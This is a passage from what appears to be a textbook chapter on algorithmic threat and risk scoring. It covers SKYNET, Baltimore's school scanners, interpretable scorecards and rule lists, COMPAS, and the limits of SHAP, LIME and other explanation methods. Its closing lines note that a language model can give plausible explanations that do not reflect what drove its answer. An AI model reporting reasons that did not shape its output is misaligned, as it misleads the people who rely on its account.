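The assumption about how cases got into the training data matters most. The correction is right if both the investigation-worthy and the harmless people in the training data resemble their counterparts in the city. But suppose investigators had chosen cases purely by features that the model also uses. Then, among people with the same features, the share of investigation-worthy cases would be the same in the training data as in the city, and 0.56 would need no correction.

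The truth probably lies between these extremes. The model flagged too many people when Amsterdam tried it on live applications, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low. That supports some correction, but it doesn't show that 9% is the right figure.

The customs office has the same problem, because contraband makes up 10% of its training cases but only 1% of ordinary traffic. The correction lowers the score for the container of tiles from 0.31 to about 0.04, so given the office's own costs, the officer should have let it go.

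### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), searched Pakistani phone records for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from two sets of slides that Edward Snowden leaked. The first set, dated June 2012 and available as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describes a scan of about 55 million phone identities that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The analysts wanted to find people who used phones the way known couriers did, without having to follow chains of calls from known suspects.

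They computed 80 features for each phone from metadata, the records of where a phone was and whom it contacted. The second set of slides, which The Intercept published on the same day, lists the behaviour that interested them, including receiving calls but never making them, swapping SIM cards or handsets, switching the phone off often, staying away overnight and travelling between Peshawar and Lahore.

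The NSA had seven known courier phones to learn from. The analysts held out one at a time and trained a model on the other six, plus random Pakistani phones that they assumed were harmless. They then checked how high the held-out phone ranked among 100,000 random ones. Their first model measured how closely each phone's data matched the couriers' average. A random forest did far better. To get more examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and added phone numbers from those reports to the training data, but only if the phones had "interesting" travel patterns.

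| Model | False positive rate at a 50% miss rate | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Closeness to the couriers' average, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The analysts wrote that they could reach very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them". Even so, Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* both pointed out that a rate of 0.18% across 55 million people means 99,000 false alarms. The better rate of 0.008% still means 4,400. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many couriers there were. If there were 100, the better model would have flagged 50 of them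 along with the 4,400 false alarms, for a precision of about 1%.

Those totals assume that the NSA flagged everyone above the threshold at which it caught half the couriers, and the slides don't show that it did. The analysts concentrated on the top 100 and top 500, which are quotas. They took the 21 phones already under surveillance in the top 500 as a sign that their method was working, and 21 is about 33 times as many as guessing would produce. But the NSA watches people for many reasons. The Intercept (2015) reported that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The slides give no evidence that most of the other 479 were couriers.

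Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide gave his watch-list number and called him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan denied both to The Intercept. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his job required him to travel and talk to militants. The model may have worked as designed, since it was built to find people who moved and called like couriers, and a reporter on this beat might well do so. SKYNET probably did not put him on the watch list, because he seems to have had a number already. The analysts still presented him as an example of what the method could find.

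In February 2016, Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup argued in Ars Technica that the NSA's methods were unsound and might be getting innocent people killed. They quoted Patrick Ball, a data scientist who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who objected that the NSA had very few known terrorists to learn from, and that its results were worthless if it had tested the model on the same records it used for training. Popular Science reported that Ball called this "bad science".

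The objection that seven couriers are too few is strong, because finding one more or one fewer changes the catch rate by 14 percentage points. The couriers may also have resembled one another because they worked together. Training on six would then make the seventh easy to find, but a courier from another network would still be hard to find. The extra phones don't solve this, because the analysts chose them partly for travel patterns they already considered suspicious. The objection that the classifier was tested on its training data is weaker, because the slides describe holding out each courier in turn. It is unclear from the slides whether the analysts also kept separate random phones for testing.

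The claim about killings goes beyond what the documents show. Martin Robbins, replying in The Guardian, questioned whether and how the NSA's results had influenced targeting. Just Security also thinks the scores were probably one source among several for analysts and commanders, rather than the sole basis for choosing targets. The second set of slides includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports. The number of deaths doesn't fit automatic killing either. Popular Science put the total killed by US drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far below 99,000. Zaidan later sued, alleging that SKYNET had led the US government to put him on a kill list. A federal judge dismissed his claim as speculation, noting that he had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a strike.

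No published document shows that a SKYNET score alone led to a death, but the scores may still have played a part. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used them, and Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Even a correct identification might not have justified an attack. Just Security notes that membership of a suspect network, the kind of result SKYNET produces, is not enough to make someone a lawful target.

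### Bag checks in Baltimore

High schools in Baltimore City use a threat classifier with similarly poor precision but much milder consequences. Students walk through scanners made by Evolv, which are meant to distinguish weapons from everyday metal objects. In a pilot, the scanners processed about 14,000 entries each morning and raised an alert for about 30% of them, WCBM reported, which is about 4,200 alerts. Most came from harmless items such as laptops, glasses cases and water bottles. The district later told a city council hearing that the scanners had found no guns in the previous school year and one BB gun so far in the current one.

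A trial in six schools allows a better estimate of precision. According to Baltimore Fishbowl, the scanners made over 73,000 scans and raised over 17,500 alerts, and staff found ten weapons. That puts precision at about 0.06%, or one alert in 1,750. The district's spokesman incorrectly put it at 1%. Nobody reported how many weapons the scanners missed, so the catch rate is unknown.

A false alert at the door usually means a bag check and a short delay for a student. On the trial figures, the alerts were worth raising if missing a weapon is at least 1,749 times as bad as a needless bag check. Many parents would accept that ratio for a gun, but perhaps fewer would for a small pocket knife. Hardly anyone would if each alert brought armed police, as the one about Taki Allen's bag of crisps did. That alert came from a different product, Omnilert, in neighbouring Baltimore County. The city district's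 spokesman told ArcaMax that its own staff check alerts to prevent students from being hurt.

The scanners cost more than the bag checks. The district's four-year contract cost $5.5 million, WCBM reported, or almost $1.4 million a year. Its old metal detectors had cost $200,000 a year, according to Government Technology. Because the scanners replaced those detectors, the ten weapons fairly measure the scanners' benefit only if the old detectors would have missed all ten.

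The district has also tried to reduce the false alerts. Its chief operating officer told WMAR that the scanners have several levels of sensitivity, and that students now take their Chromebooks out of their bags before walking through. Students also remove binders, umbrellas and metal glasses cases, Government Technology reported. Removing these items should lower the false positive rate without changing the threshold, but they no longer go through the scanner. Ethan Eblaghie, a senior at one of the schools, worried that someone could hide a knife in a binder.

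## Models that can be read directly

The customs officer who reviewed the container of tiles knew that its score was 0.31 and that its importer had registered only a month earlier, but she had to guess how much the new registration had raised the score. With some models she could have looked it up, because the whole calculation fits on a page or in a few charts.

### Scorecards and rule lists

A scorecard may look as if an official wrote it by hand even when an algorithm chose its rows and points. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, used a program called RiskSLIM to build one from 1,956 records in Broward County, Florida. A defendant gets one point for being 31 or younger, one for having at least four earlier misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. The total gives the chance of a new charge within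 two years that ends in a conviction:

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

These percentages come from the formula 1/(1 + e^(2 − points)), so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

RiskSLIM searches for scorecard points that keep the average loss low while using few features. The points for each feature must be a whole number between −10 and 10, and each feature with nonzero points adds a fixed penalty. Rudin, who helped develop the program, says that rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is easier but tends to produce less accurate scorecards.

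A rule list works through its rules in order and stops at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that produced this list for Broward County:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
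3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list returns "no arrest" for a 30-year-old with three prior offences, and a fourth offence would change that answer. It also treats 19-year-old men differently from 19-year-old women, which anyone reading the list can see and object to.

CORELS minimises the share of training cases that the list gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The program builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that each unfinished list could achieve when completed. If that total is worse than that of the best finished list so far, the program discards the unfinished list and every list that extends it. Once no candidates remain, the program has proved that no other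 list made from the same possible rules has a lower total on the training data.

That proof assumes that a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. The list also gives only a yes or a no, so an agency that thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm has no threshold to adjust and would have to build a new list.

### One curve per feature

On a scorecard, an importer who registered 89 days ago might get two points and one who registered 91 days ago none. An additive model can replace the fixed points with a curve for each feature:

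g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + … + fk(xk).

The label y is 1 for a threat and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability p that the case is a threat. The function g converts p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Every case starts from the same value, b0, and each curve f gives the amount to add or subtract for one feature's value.

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a modern version that learns these curves from small decision trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced a free implementation. Suppose the customs office trains an EBM on three features: days since the importer registered, declared value per kilogram, and whether the container changed ships. The model starts by giving every container the same score. It then grows a shallow tree that uses only the days since registration. If new importers smuggled more often than the model predicts, the tree's correction raises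 their scores, but the program applies only a small fraction of it, perhaps a hundredth. The next tree uses only declared value to correct the errors that remain. A third does the same with the change of ships, and then the program returns to the days since registration.

After thousands of such rounds, the program adds up all the trees that used the registration date. Since those trees used no other feature, their sum is a single curve that staff can plot. The small steps matter when features overlap. If new importers also tend to declare low values, full steps would give most of the credit to whichever feature came first, while small steps divide it between the two.

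Here is how the finished model might have scored the container of tiles:

| Term | This container | Added to the log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, b0 | same for all | −2.2 | starts at 0.11 |
| Days since importer registered | 30 | +1.1 | × 3.0 |
| Declared value per kilogram | typical for tiles | −0.2 | × 0.8 |
| Changed ships | yes | +0.5 | × 1.6 |
| Total | | −0.8 | 0.45 |

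Odds of 0.45 correspond to a probability of 0.31. The officer can see that the registration date contributed most to the score. She can also work out what the score would have been if the importer had traded for years. If the curve gives −0.3 for such a company, the total is −2.2 and the score is 0.10, well below the threshold of 0.25. The Court of Justice suggested that Dun & Bradstreet might give its customer this sort of answer.

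The calculation is exact, but it describes only the model. It doesn't show that new registration causes smuggling, or that the score is calibrated.

An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features. If changing ships were suspicious only when the importer was new, the model would need a grid of values for the two features together. Staff can still read a grid, but it is harder to tell how much each feature contributed. A model with many features is also hard to follow, because an EBM normally keeps a curve for every feature and nobody can hold a hundred curves in mind at once, even simple ones.

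### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that agencies should use models like these for decisions that can seriously harm people, instead of using opaque models and trying to explain them. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. The simpler model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misdescribes the original in one case in ten.

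Even if an imitation predicts the original model's output perfectly, explanations drawn from it can be wrong. Suppose an opaque model uses age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. An imitation could reproduce its scores from race, which would suggest that a defendant scored high because he is black, although the original never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS.

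A readable model also makes it easier to account for facts that aren't in the database. Wang, Han and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that adds four points for past drug arrests, where a court might subtract three for drug treatment. The court still has to judge how much to subtract, but it knows what the original points were for.

Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are more accurate for tables of records whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of convictions. She reasons that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. She also reports that when her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while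 readable results helped them find and correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

She proposes that governments consider banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how well readable ones perform on the same task. This seems easier to defend because it would show any accuracy lost by using a readable model and let others judge whether the loss is worth accepting.

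### COMPAS against two features

COMPAS has become the standard test case for this argument. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) nearly matched COMPAS with a model that used two features, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. A version with seven features was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Angelino and colleagues found that CORELS rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data.

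Dressel and Farid also compared COMPAS with people presumed to have no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants. Individually, these people correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about 62% of the time. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that pooling the answers for each of the 1,000 defendants raised accuracy to 67%, statistically the same as the 65.2% for COMPAS. Since 48% of these defendants were arrested again, always predicting no new arrest would have been correct for 52%.

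In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected that the experiment had given the volunteers an advantage. The descriptions contained almost only facts known to predict reoffending, and the volunteers learned after each answer whether they had been right. A judge has to pick the useful facts out of a long file and rarely learns what happened afterwards.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 people. Under conditions close to those of the original study, volunteers were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%, almost the same result as before. They then asked about arrests for violent crime, for which only 11% of the defendants were later arrested. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, volunteers who received feedback 83%, and volunteers without feedback 60%. Predicting that nobody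 would be arrested for violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time.

Ranking people by risk was a more informative test. Lin and colleagues gave the volunteers ten extra facts about each person in another dataset, where 9% of people returned to prison. The half that the volunteers thought riskiest included 58% of those who returned, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by LSI-R, an existing risk tool, and 80% when ranked by a logistic regression.

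So Dressel and Farid's result for untrained people holds only in favourable conditions. Their result for simple models is better supported, because the most accurate method in the ranking test was a logistic regression, an additive model whose curves are straight lines. But the regression ranked people better when it had the ten extra facts, so two features won't always be enough.

### What readability costs

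COMPAS is a weak benchmark because experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm. A fairer comparison is between readable models and the best opaque ones trained on the same records. Wang, Han and colleagues made this comparison for six types of crime over two periods, using the Broward data and about 250,000 records from Kentucky. The table gives the difference in AUROC, in percentage points, between the best readable model and the best opaque one.

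| | Two-year predictions | Six-month predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Broward County | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| Kentucky | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.5 |

A difference of 0.9 points means that one model ranks nine more of every 1,000 pairs correctly. Where a model was trained mattered far more. For new crimes of any kind within two years, readable models trained in Broward scored 4.6 to 12 points lower in Kentucky than models trained there.

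The best-performing readable models in this study were mostly EBMs and similar additive models. Scorecards did worse than the other readable models in Kentucky, so a model that fits on one page may be less accurate than one that is read as a set of charts.

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft compared their EBM with other models on five datasets. On 284,807 credit records labeled for fraud, the EBM had an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.981 for XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, and 0.979 for logistic regression. The EBM did best on records of heart disease and tied for first on income. They ran every model with its default settings, so tuning could change the rankings.

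Small gaps in AUROC can still matter when threats are rare. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but an agency that investigates only the 500 highest-scoring people out of a million uses just one. Two models with almost the same AUROC could find quite different numbers of threats in their top 500, so the agency should compare them at the threshold it means to use.

### Images, text and activity logs

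All these comparisons use tables. A photograph consists of millions of pixels, with no column for "gun", so a short list of important pixels would explain nothing. For images, Rudin describes a neural network that learns typical parts of each class from its training pictures. To identify a bird, the network compares the head, throat and feathers with these stored parts and adds up the weighted similarities. Users can see which parts it matched. Rudin says that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

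They are only partly readable, though. If a school's gun detector worked this way, it might show that it had matched the edge of a crisp bag to the grip of a pistol, and a guard could dismiss the alert at once. But the network also learned how to measure similarity, and the guard couldn't read why it rated the two shapes as similar.

Developers can turn text and activity logs into meaningful features before building a model. Rudin's work on the electrical grid included free-text repair tickets, and the most accurate models her team found were sparse ones built on such features. A company could likewise reduce an employee's activity log to the number of night-time logins and the amount of data copied, and use those as inputs to an EBM. The model would miss anything the features left out, such as the order of events. An intruder who logs in, turns off the alarms and copies a database might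 produce the same daily totals as an administrator doing maintenance. A network given the whole sequence could in principle tell them apart, so Rudin's case is much weaker here than for court records.

### Gaming and trade secrets

People can learn from a published scorecard how to lower their risk scores. Rudin argues that if they can do so without becoming less risky, the score was badly designed. Someone who improves their credit score, for instance, should become more creditworthy.

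That works for features that are hard to change, such as age, and for changes that reduce the danger itself. It works less well against an opponent. If the customs office published its curves, a smuggler could buy a company that had registered years ago and ship the same contraband with a lower score. The registration date may be a useful clue only while smugglers don't know the model uses it. The office could instead let a court or an auditor read the model without publishing it.

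Companies have a commercial reason for secrecy too. Few courts would pay for each prediction if they could use a free three-line list instead. Rudin sees policy as the only solution, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model. COMPAS itself might be readable if its owner published it. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) conjecture from its scores and documentation that it is an additive model with a nonlinear term for age.

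### A clear view of the wrong target

Readability helps most with spotting bad features. In 1928 the criminologist Ernest Burgess devised a scorecard that treated being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" as a sign of risk, and readers can see what is wrong with that without a statistical test. Bad labels are harder to spot. The scorecard that RiskSLIM produced for Kentucky has only three rows, which give one point each for having at least two, three and five prior arrests. But if heavier policing has given some people extra arrests, the card will turn those into higher scores, and a judge could not tell this from reading it.

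The same is true of the hospital software that used cost as a stand-in for illness. If the manufacturer had built it as an EBM, doctors could have plotted every curve, and the curves might have looked sensible because the model would have predicted cost well. Amsterdam's welfare model was an EBM with 15 features, and the city still withdrew it after a trial. Its curves could show how each feature affected the score, but not whether staff had been right to label the earlier cases "investigation worthy".

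## Explaining one score from an opaque model

Amsterdam's model came with a curve for every feature, but ensembles of several hundred trees and neural networks have no such curves. Agencies that use these models often turn to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate program runs the finished model on altered inputs and uses the results to describe one score.

Suppose the customs office has switched to a large ensemble, and a container of machine parts gets a score of 0.70. Its importer registered last month, and it changed ships on the way. To find out how much each fact mattered, an analyst changes them and runs the model again:

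| Importer | Changed ships | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Established | No | 0.10 |
| New | No | 0.30 |
| Established | Yes | 0.20 |
| New | Yes | 0.70 |

The new registration adds 0.20 to the score of a container that stayed on one ship, but 0.50 to the score of one that changed ships. The two facts together add 0.60, twice the sum of what each adds alone. The registration's contribution therefore has no single value until someone decides how to divide the extra 0.30 between them.

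### Dividing the score between features

The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, can also divide a change in a model's score among features. The analyst introduces the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. The new registration adds 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 if it comes first and 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 if it comes second, for an average of 0.35. The change of ships adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, for an average of 0.25. The two averages add up to the full 0.60 increase.

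For any number of features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out feature i. The term f(S) is the score when only the features in S have the case's own values. The factorials give the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, there are two possible subsets S, and each has a share of one half.

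Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the version most people now use. They showed that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions and the starting value must add up to the score. A missing feature must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, that feature's contribution must not shrink.

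Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because even 20 features have over a million subsets. SHAP programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets or use shortcuts designed for a particular kind of model.

### Compared with what?

The analyst's starting value of 0.10 belongs to a container from an established importer that stayed on one ship. She could have chosen a different comparison, and the contributions would then change even though the model and the container stayed the same:

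| Comparison containers (none changed ships) | Starting value | New registration | Change of ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| From established importers | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| From new importers | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Half from each | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.325 |

Every row is correct. The second row explains why this container scored higher than others from new importers, so the registration date's contribution is zero. An officer who saw only that row might conclude that the model ignores registration dates.

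Analysts usually take the comparison cases from the training data. At the customs office, those cases are suspicious-looking containers, many of which probably came from new importers. A SHAP chart based on them would attribute less of the score to the registration than a chart based on ordinary traffic would.

Correlated features cause a further difficulty. To calculate f(S), the program has to fill in the features outside S, and the simplest way is to copy their values from other cases chosen at random. This may create an impossible importer, such as one that registered 30 days ago and has made 400 shipments over ten years. The model never trained on such a case, so its score is close to arbitrary, but the program still includes it in the average.

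The program could instead fill in only values that occur together with the known ones, but this can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to new importers and 0.10 to all others, and never uses the country column. Half the importers are new, and all of the new ones, and no others, come from one country. For a new importer, learning either the country or the registration first raises the expected score from the average of 0.40 to 0.70, and learning the other adds nothing. The 0.30 increase is therefore split equally, with 0.15 for each feature. If the program fills in values at random, registration gets 0.30 and country gets zero.

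Someone checking for discrimination may want either result. Random filling shows that this model does not use the country column, while the other method shows that its scores still differ by country. A SHAP chart is easy to misread if it is not labeled with the method used.

Correlated features also make explanations unstable when an agency retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It starts from Rudin's point that different models can fit the same data about equally well. If registration date and number of past shipments carry nearly the same information, this year's model may rely on the first and next year's on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model will then put a different feature first, even though most scores hardly change.

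### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the opaque model with a simple one that only has to work near a single case. Lundberg and Lee describe how it treats a picture. For a gun detector's false alarm over a crisp bag, the steps would be these:

1. Divide the picture into patches.
2. Make many copies, each with a different random set of patches replaced by the average colour of the pixels around them.
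3. Run the detector on every copy and record the scores.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are intact. Copies that are closer to the original picture count for more, and a penalty keeps the model simple.

Each patch gets a weight, and the program highlights the patches with the largest weights. If these patches lie along the edge of the bag, a guard can see that the edge set off the alarm. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is the squared difference between g and the detector f, weighted by closeness π, and Ω is the penalty.

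LIME's result depends on which inputs count as close to the case being explained. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.30 to importers who registered in the last 90 days and 0.10 to everyone else, and this importer registered 30 days ago. If LIME only varies the date by up to 20 days, the score doesn't change and the registration date gets a weight of zero. If LIME varies the date over two years, its explanation will show that older registrations lower the score. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's weighting and penalty are rules of thumb, and that its contributions may not add up to the score. They also found a weighting that makes the same regression produce Shapley values, and their Kernel SHAP program uses it.

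With a neural network, an analyst can also calculate the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly. Integrated Gradients averages this rate along a straight path from a reference input, such as an all-black picture, to the real input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's values in the two inputs.

### What would have removed the flag

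A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have brought the score below the threshold. The office's threshold is 0.25. If the importer of the container of machine parts had been an established one, the container would have scored 0.20 and would not have been flagged. If the container had stayed on one ship, it would have scored 0.30 and would still have been flagged.

An established importer would not have been flagged, although the SHAP values suggest otherwise. Subtracting the registration's 0.35 from 0.70 leaves 0.35, which is still high enough to be flagged. This subtraction removes too little because SHAP gives the registration only part of the extra 0.30 that the two facts produce together, and all of that 0.30 disappears if either fact changes.

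With more features, a program has to search for a counterfactual. Among altered cases x′ that score below the threshold t, it looks for the one closest to the real case x, minimising d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < t. The developer has to define the distance d, which means deciding whether a year's difference in registration is larger or smaller than a difference of €5 per kilogram in declared value. Different definitions produce different explanations, and several may be true at once, so an agency that gives only one is choosing which fact the person hears about.

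The search can also suggest changes that make no sense. Telling a defendant that he would have scored lower if he were ten years older may help him understand the score, but he can't act on it. Other changes, such as declaring a higher value for the same goods, are possible but don't make the case any safer. A counterfactual is useful because anyone who can run the model can check it.

### Imitating the whole model

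A surrogate tree is a small decision tree that describes the opaque model's behaviour across many cases. The analyst runs the model on a large set of cases, then trains the tree to predict which ones the model flags. The tree's fidelity is the share of new cases on which it agrees with the model.

Like accuracy, fidelity can be uninformative when flags are rare. A tree that never flagged anything would agree with the original customs model on 94% of containers but explain none of its alerts. The analyst should therefore also measure agreement on the flagged cases alone.

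Researchers have used surrogate trees to find faults in computer security models. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) built Trustee, a program that uses a trained model and its training data to produce a decision tree and a report on whether the model can be trusted. They applied it to published detectors that other researchers could fully reproduce. Some had learned shortcuts, some relied on spurious correlations, and some were vulnerable to traffic unlike their training data.

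Suppose a laboratory records all its attacks from one computer and all its ordinary traffic from others, and every packet from the attack computer carries a setting that packets from the others lack. A detector can reach almost perfect accuracy by checking that setting. An ordinary test will not expose this shortcut, because the test recordings come from the same laboratory. If a surrogate tree checks that setting first, an engineer who knows the network will notice at once.

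Rudin's objection that an imitation sometimes misdescribes the original matters less for this purpose, because the tree only has to suggest which packet setting might be triggering the alarm. The engineer can then change that setting in some harmless packets and see whether the real detector raises the alarm.

CrowdStrike, a security company, reports a similar benefit from SHAP. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's detector for intruders who log in to a customer's security software and misuse it, for instance by turning off alerts. An anomaly detector filters the events, and a formula combines its anomaly score with risk scores for things like the user's internet address. With each alert, investigators receive the ten features that contributed most to the anomaly score. During a trial, they noticed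 that certain features kept appearing in false alarms, and the developers corrected some inputs and lowered or removed some risk factors.

In five months of live use, investigators reviewed 173 of the new system's alerts and found that 23 (13%) were real, compared with 71 of 1,925 (4%) from the company's older rules. The explanations may account for little of this improvement, because the two systems differed in many other ways. Drew and colleagues did not test the new system without explanations or measure whether the explanations led investigators to better decisions. The SHAP values also explain only the anomaly score, one of six inputs to the final score.

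In both cases, people used explanations to find a pattern across many decisions and could then look for its cause in the data. Explaining one person's score is harder to get right, because the errors can't average out over many decisions.

### When the methods disagree

An analyst who explains the same score with several methods will often get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

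The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients. One test used records of 4,937 defendants, with seven features each. They trained a neural network to predict whether COMPAS had rated each person high or low risk, then used every method to rank the seven features for the same people. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

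The methods disagreed more about a network that sorted news stories by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same position in both lists. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both ranked large patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (identical rankings give 1). Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

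Some of this disagreement is harmless. A gradient shows how a small change in the input would affect the score, while SHAP explains why the score differs from an average, so the two can disagree and both be correct. But practitioners seem to have no good way of deciding which one they need. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

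*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more closely, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. This would spare analysts some confusion, but it would not show that the explanations are right, because two methods can make the same mistake.

### What a contribution cannot tell the user

People often want to learn from a SHAP value whether the score would go down if a feature changed, or whether the model uses that feature at all. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing on such questions unless the user knows more about the model.

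The theorem covers every method with two properties. The first, which the paper calls completeness, is that the contributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score. The second, linearity, is that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's contribution is what it would be if that feature's function were the whole model.

A model with one feature shows why the first property, completeness, causes trouble. Suppose the score depends only on the days since an importer registered. An importer at day 30 scores 0.30 and the average score is 0.20, so completeness forces the contribution to be +0.10. These numbers fit a model in which the score falls every day, and also one in which it rises until day 60 and then falls. Ten more days would lower the score in the first model and raise it in the second, but the contribution is +0.10 in both. The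 contribution depends on an average over importers of every age, so it doesn't show how the score changes near day 30.

The general proof extends this to models with many features. For any behaviour near the case and any contribution, it is possible to construct a model that has both. A user who sees only the contribution therefore can't tell whether the score is rising or falling. If a test based on SHAP values correctly identifies models whose score rises with probability p, it gets some models whose score falls wrong with probability at least p, or arbitrarily close to p.

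The theorem applies to models flexible enough that their behavior can vary freely away from the case being explained, which includes ordinary neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, where SHAP gives the right answer. It concerns the worst case, so real networks might have been easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five datasets of records and three of images. They trained ten networks on each, then changed one feature at a time to see how the score responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the records, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, but on the images every method was close to guessing.

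SHAP's contributions still add up to the score despite these results. But an officer can't infer from "+0.35 for new registration" that the score would fall by 0.35 if the importer were established.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly, by changing the feature and running it again. They also calculate how many runs are enough. Let L be the fastest rate at which the score can change as the feature changes. To detect whether the score moves by at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ, n random trials succeed with a probability of at least

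1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance of detecting the effect. The number of trials needed grows very quickly if the features have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000. A computer can run that many trials, but the guarantee depends on knowing L, and a model with sudden jumps has no finite L.

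### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can explain its answer in plain sentences, which are easier to read than a chart of contributions. But the explanation can be plausible and still wrong, because the model can give reasons that didn't influence its answer.

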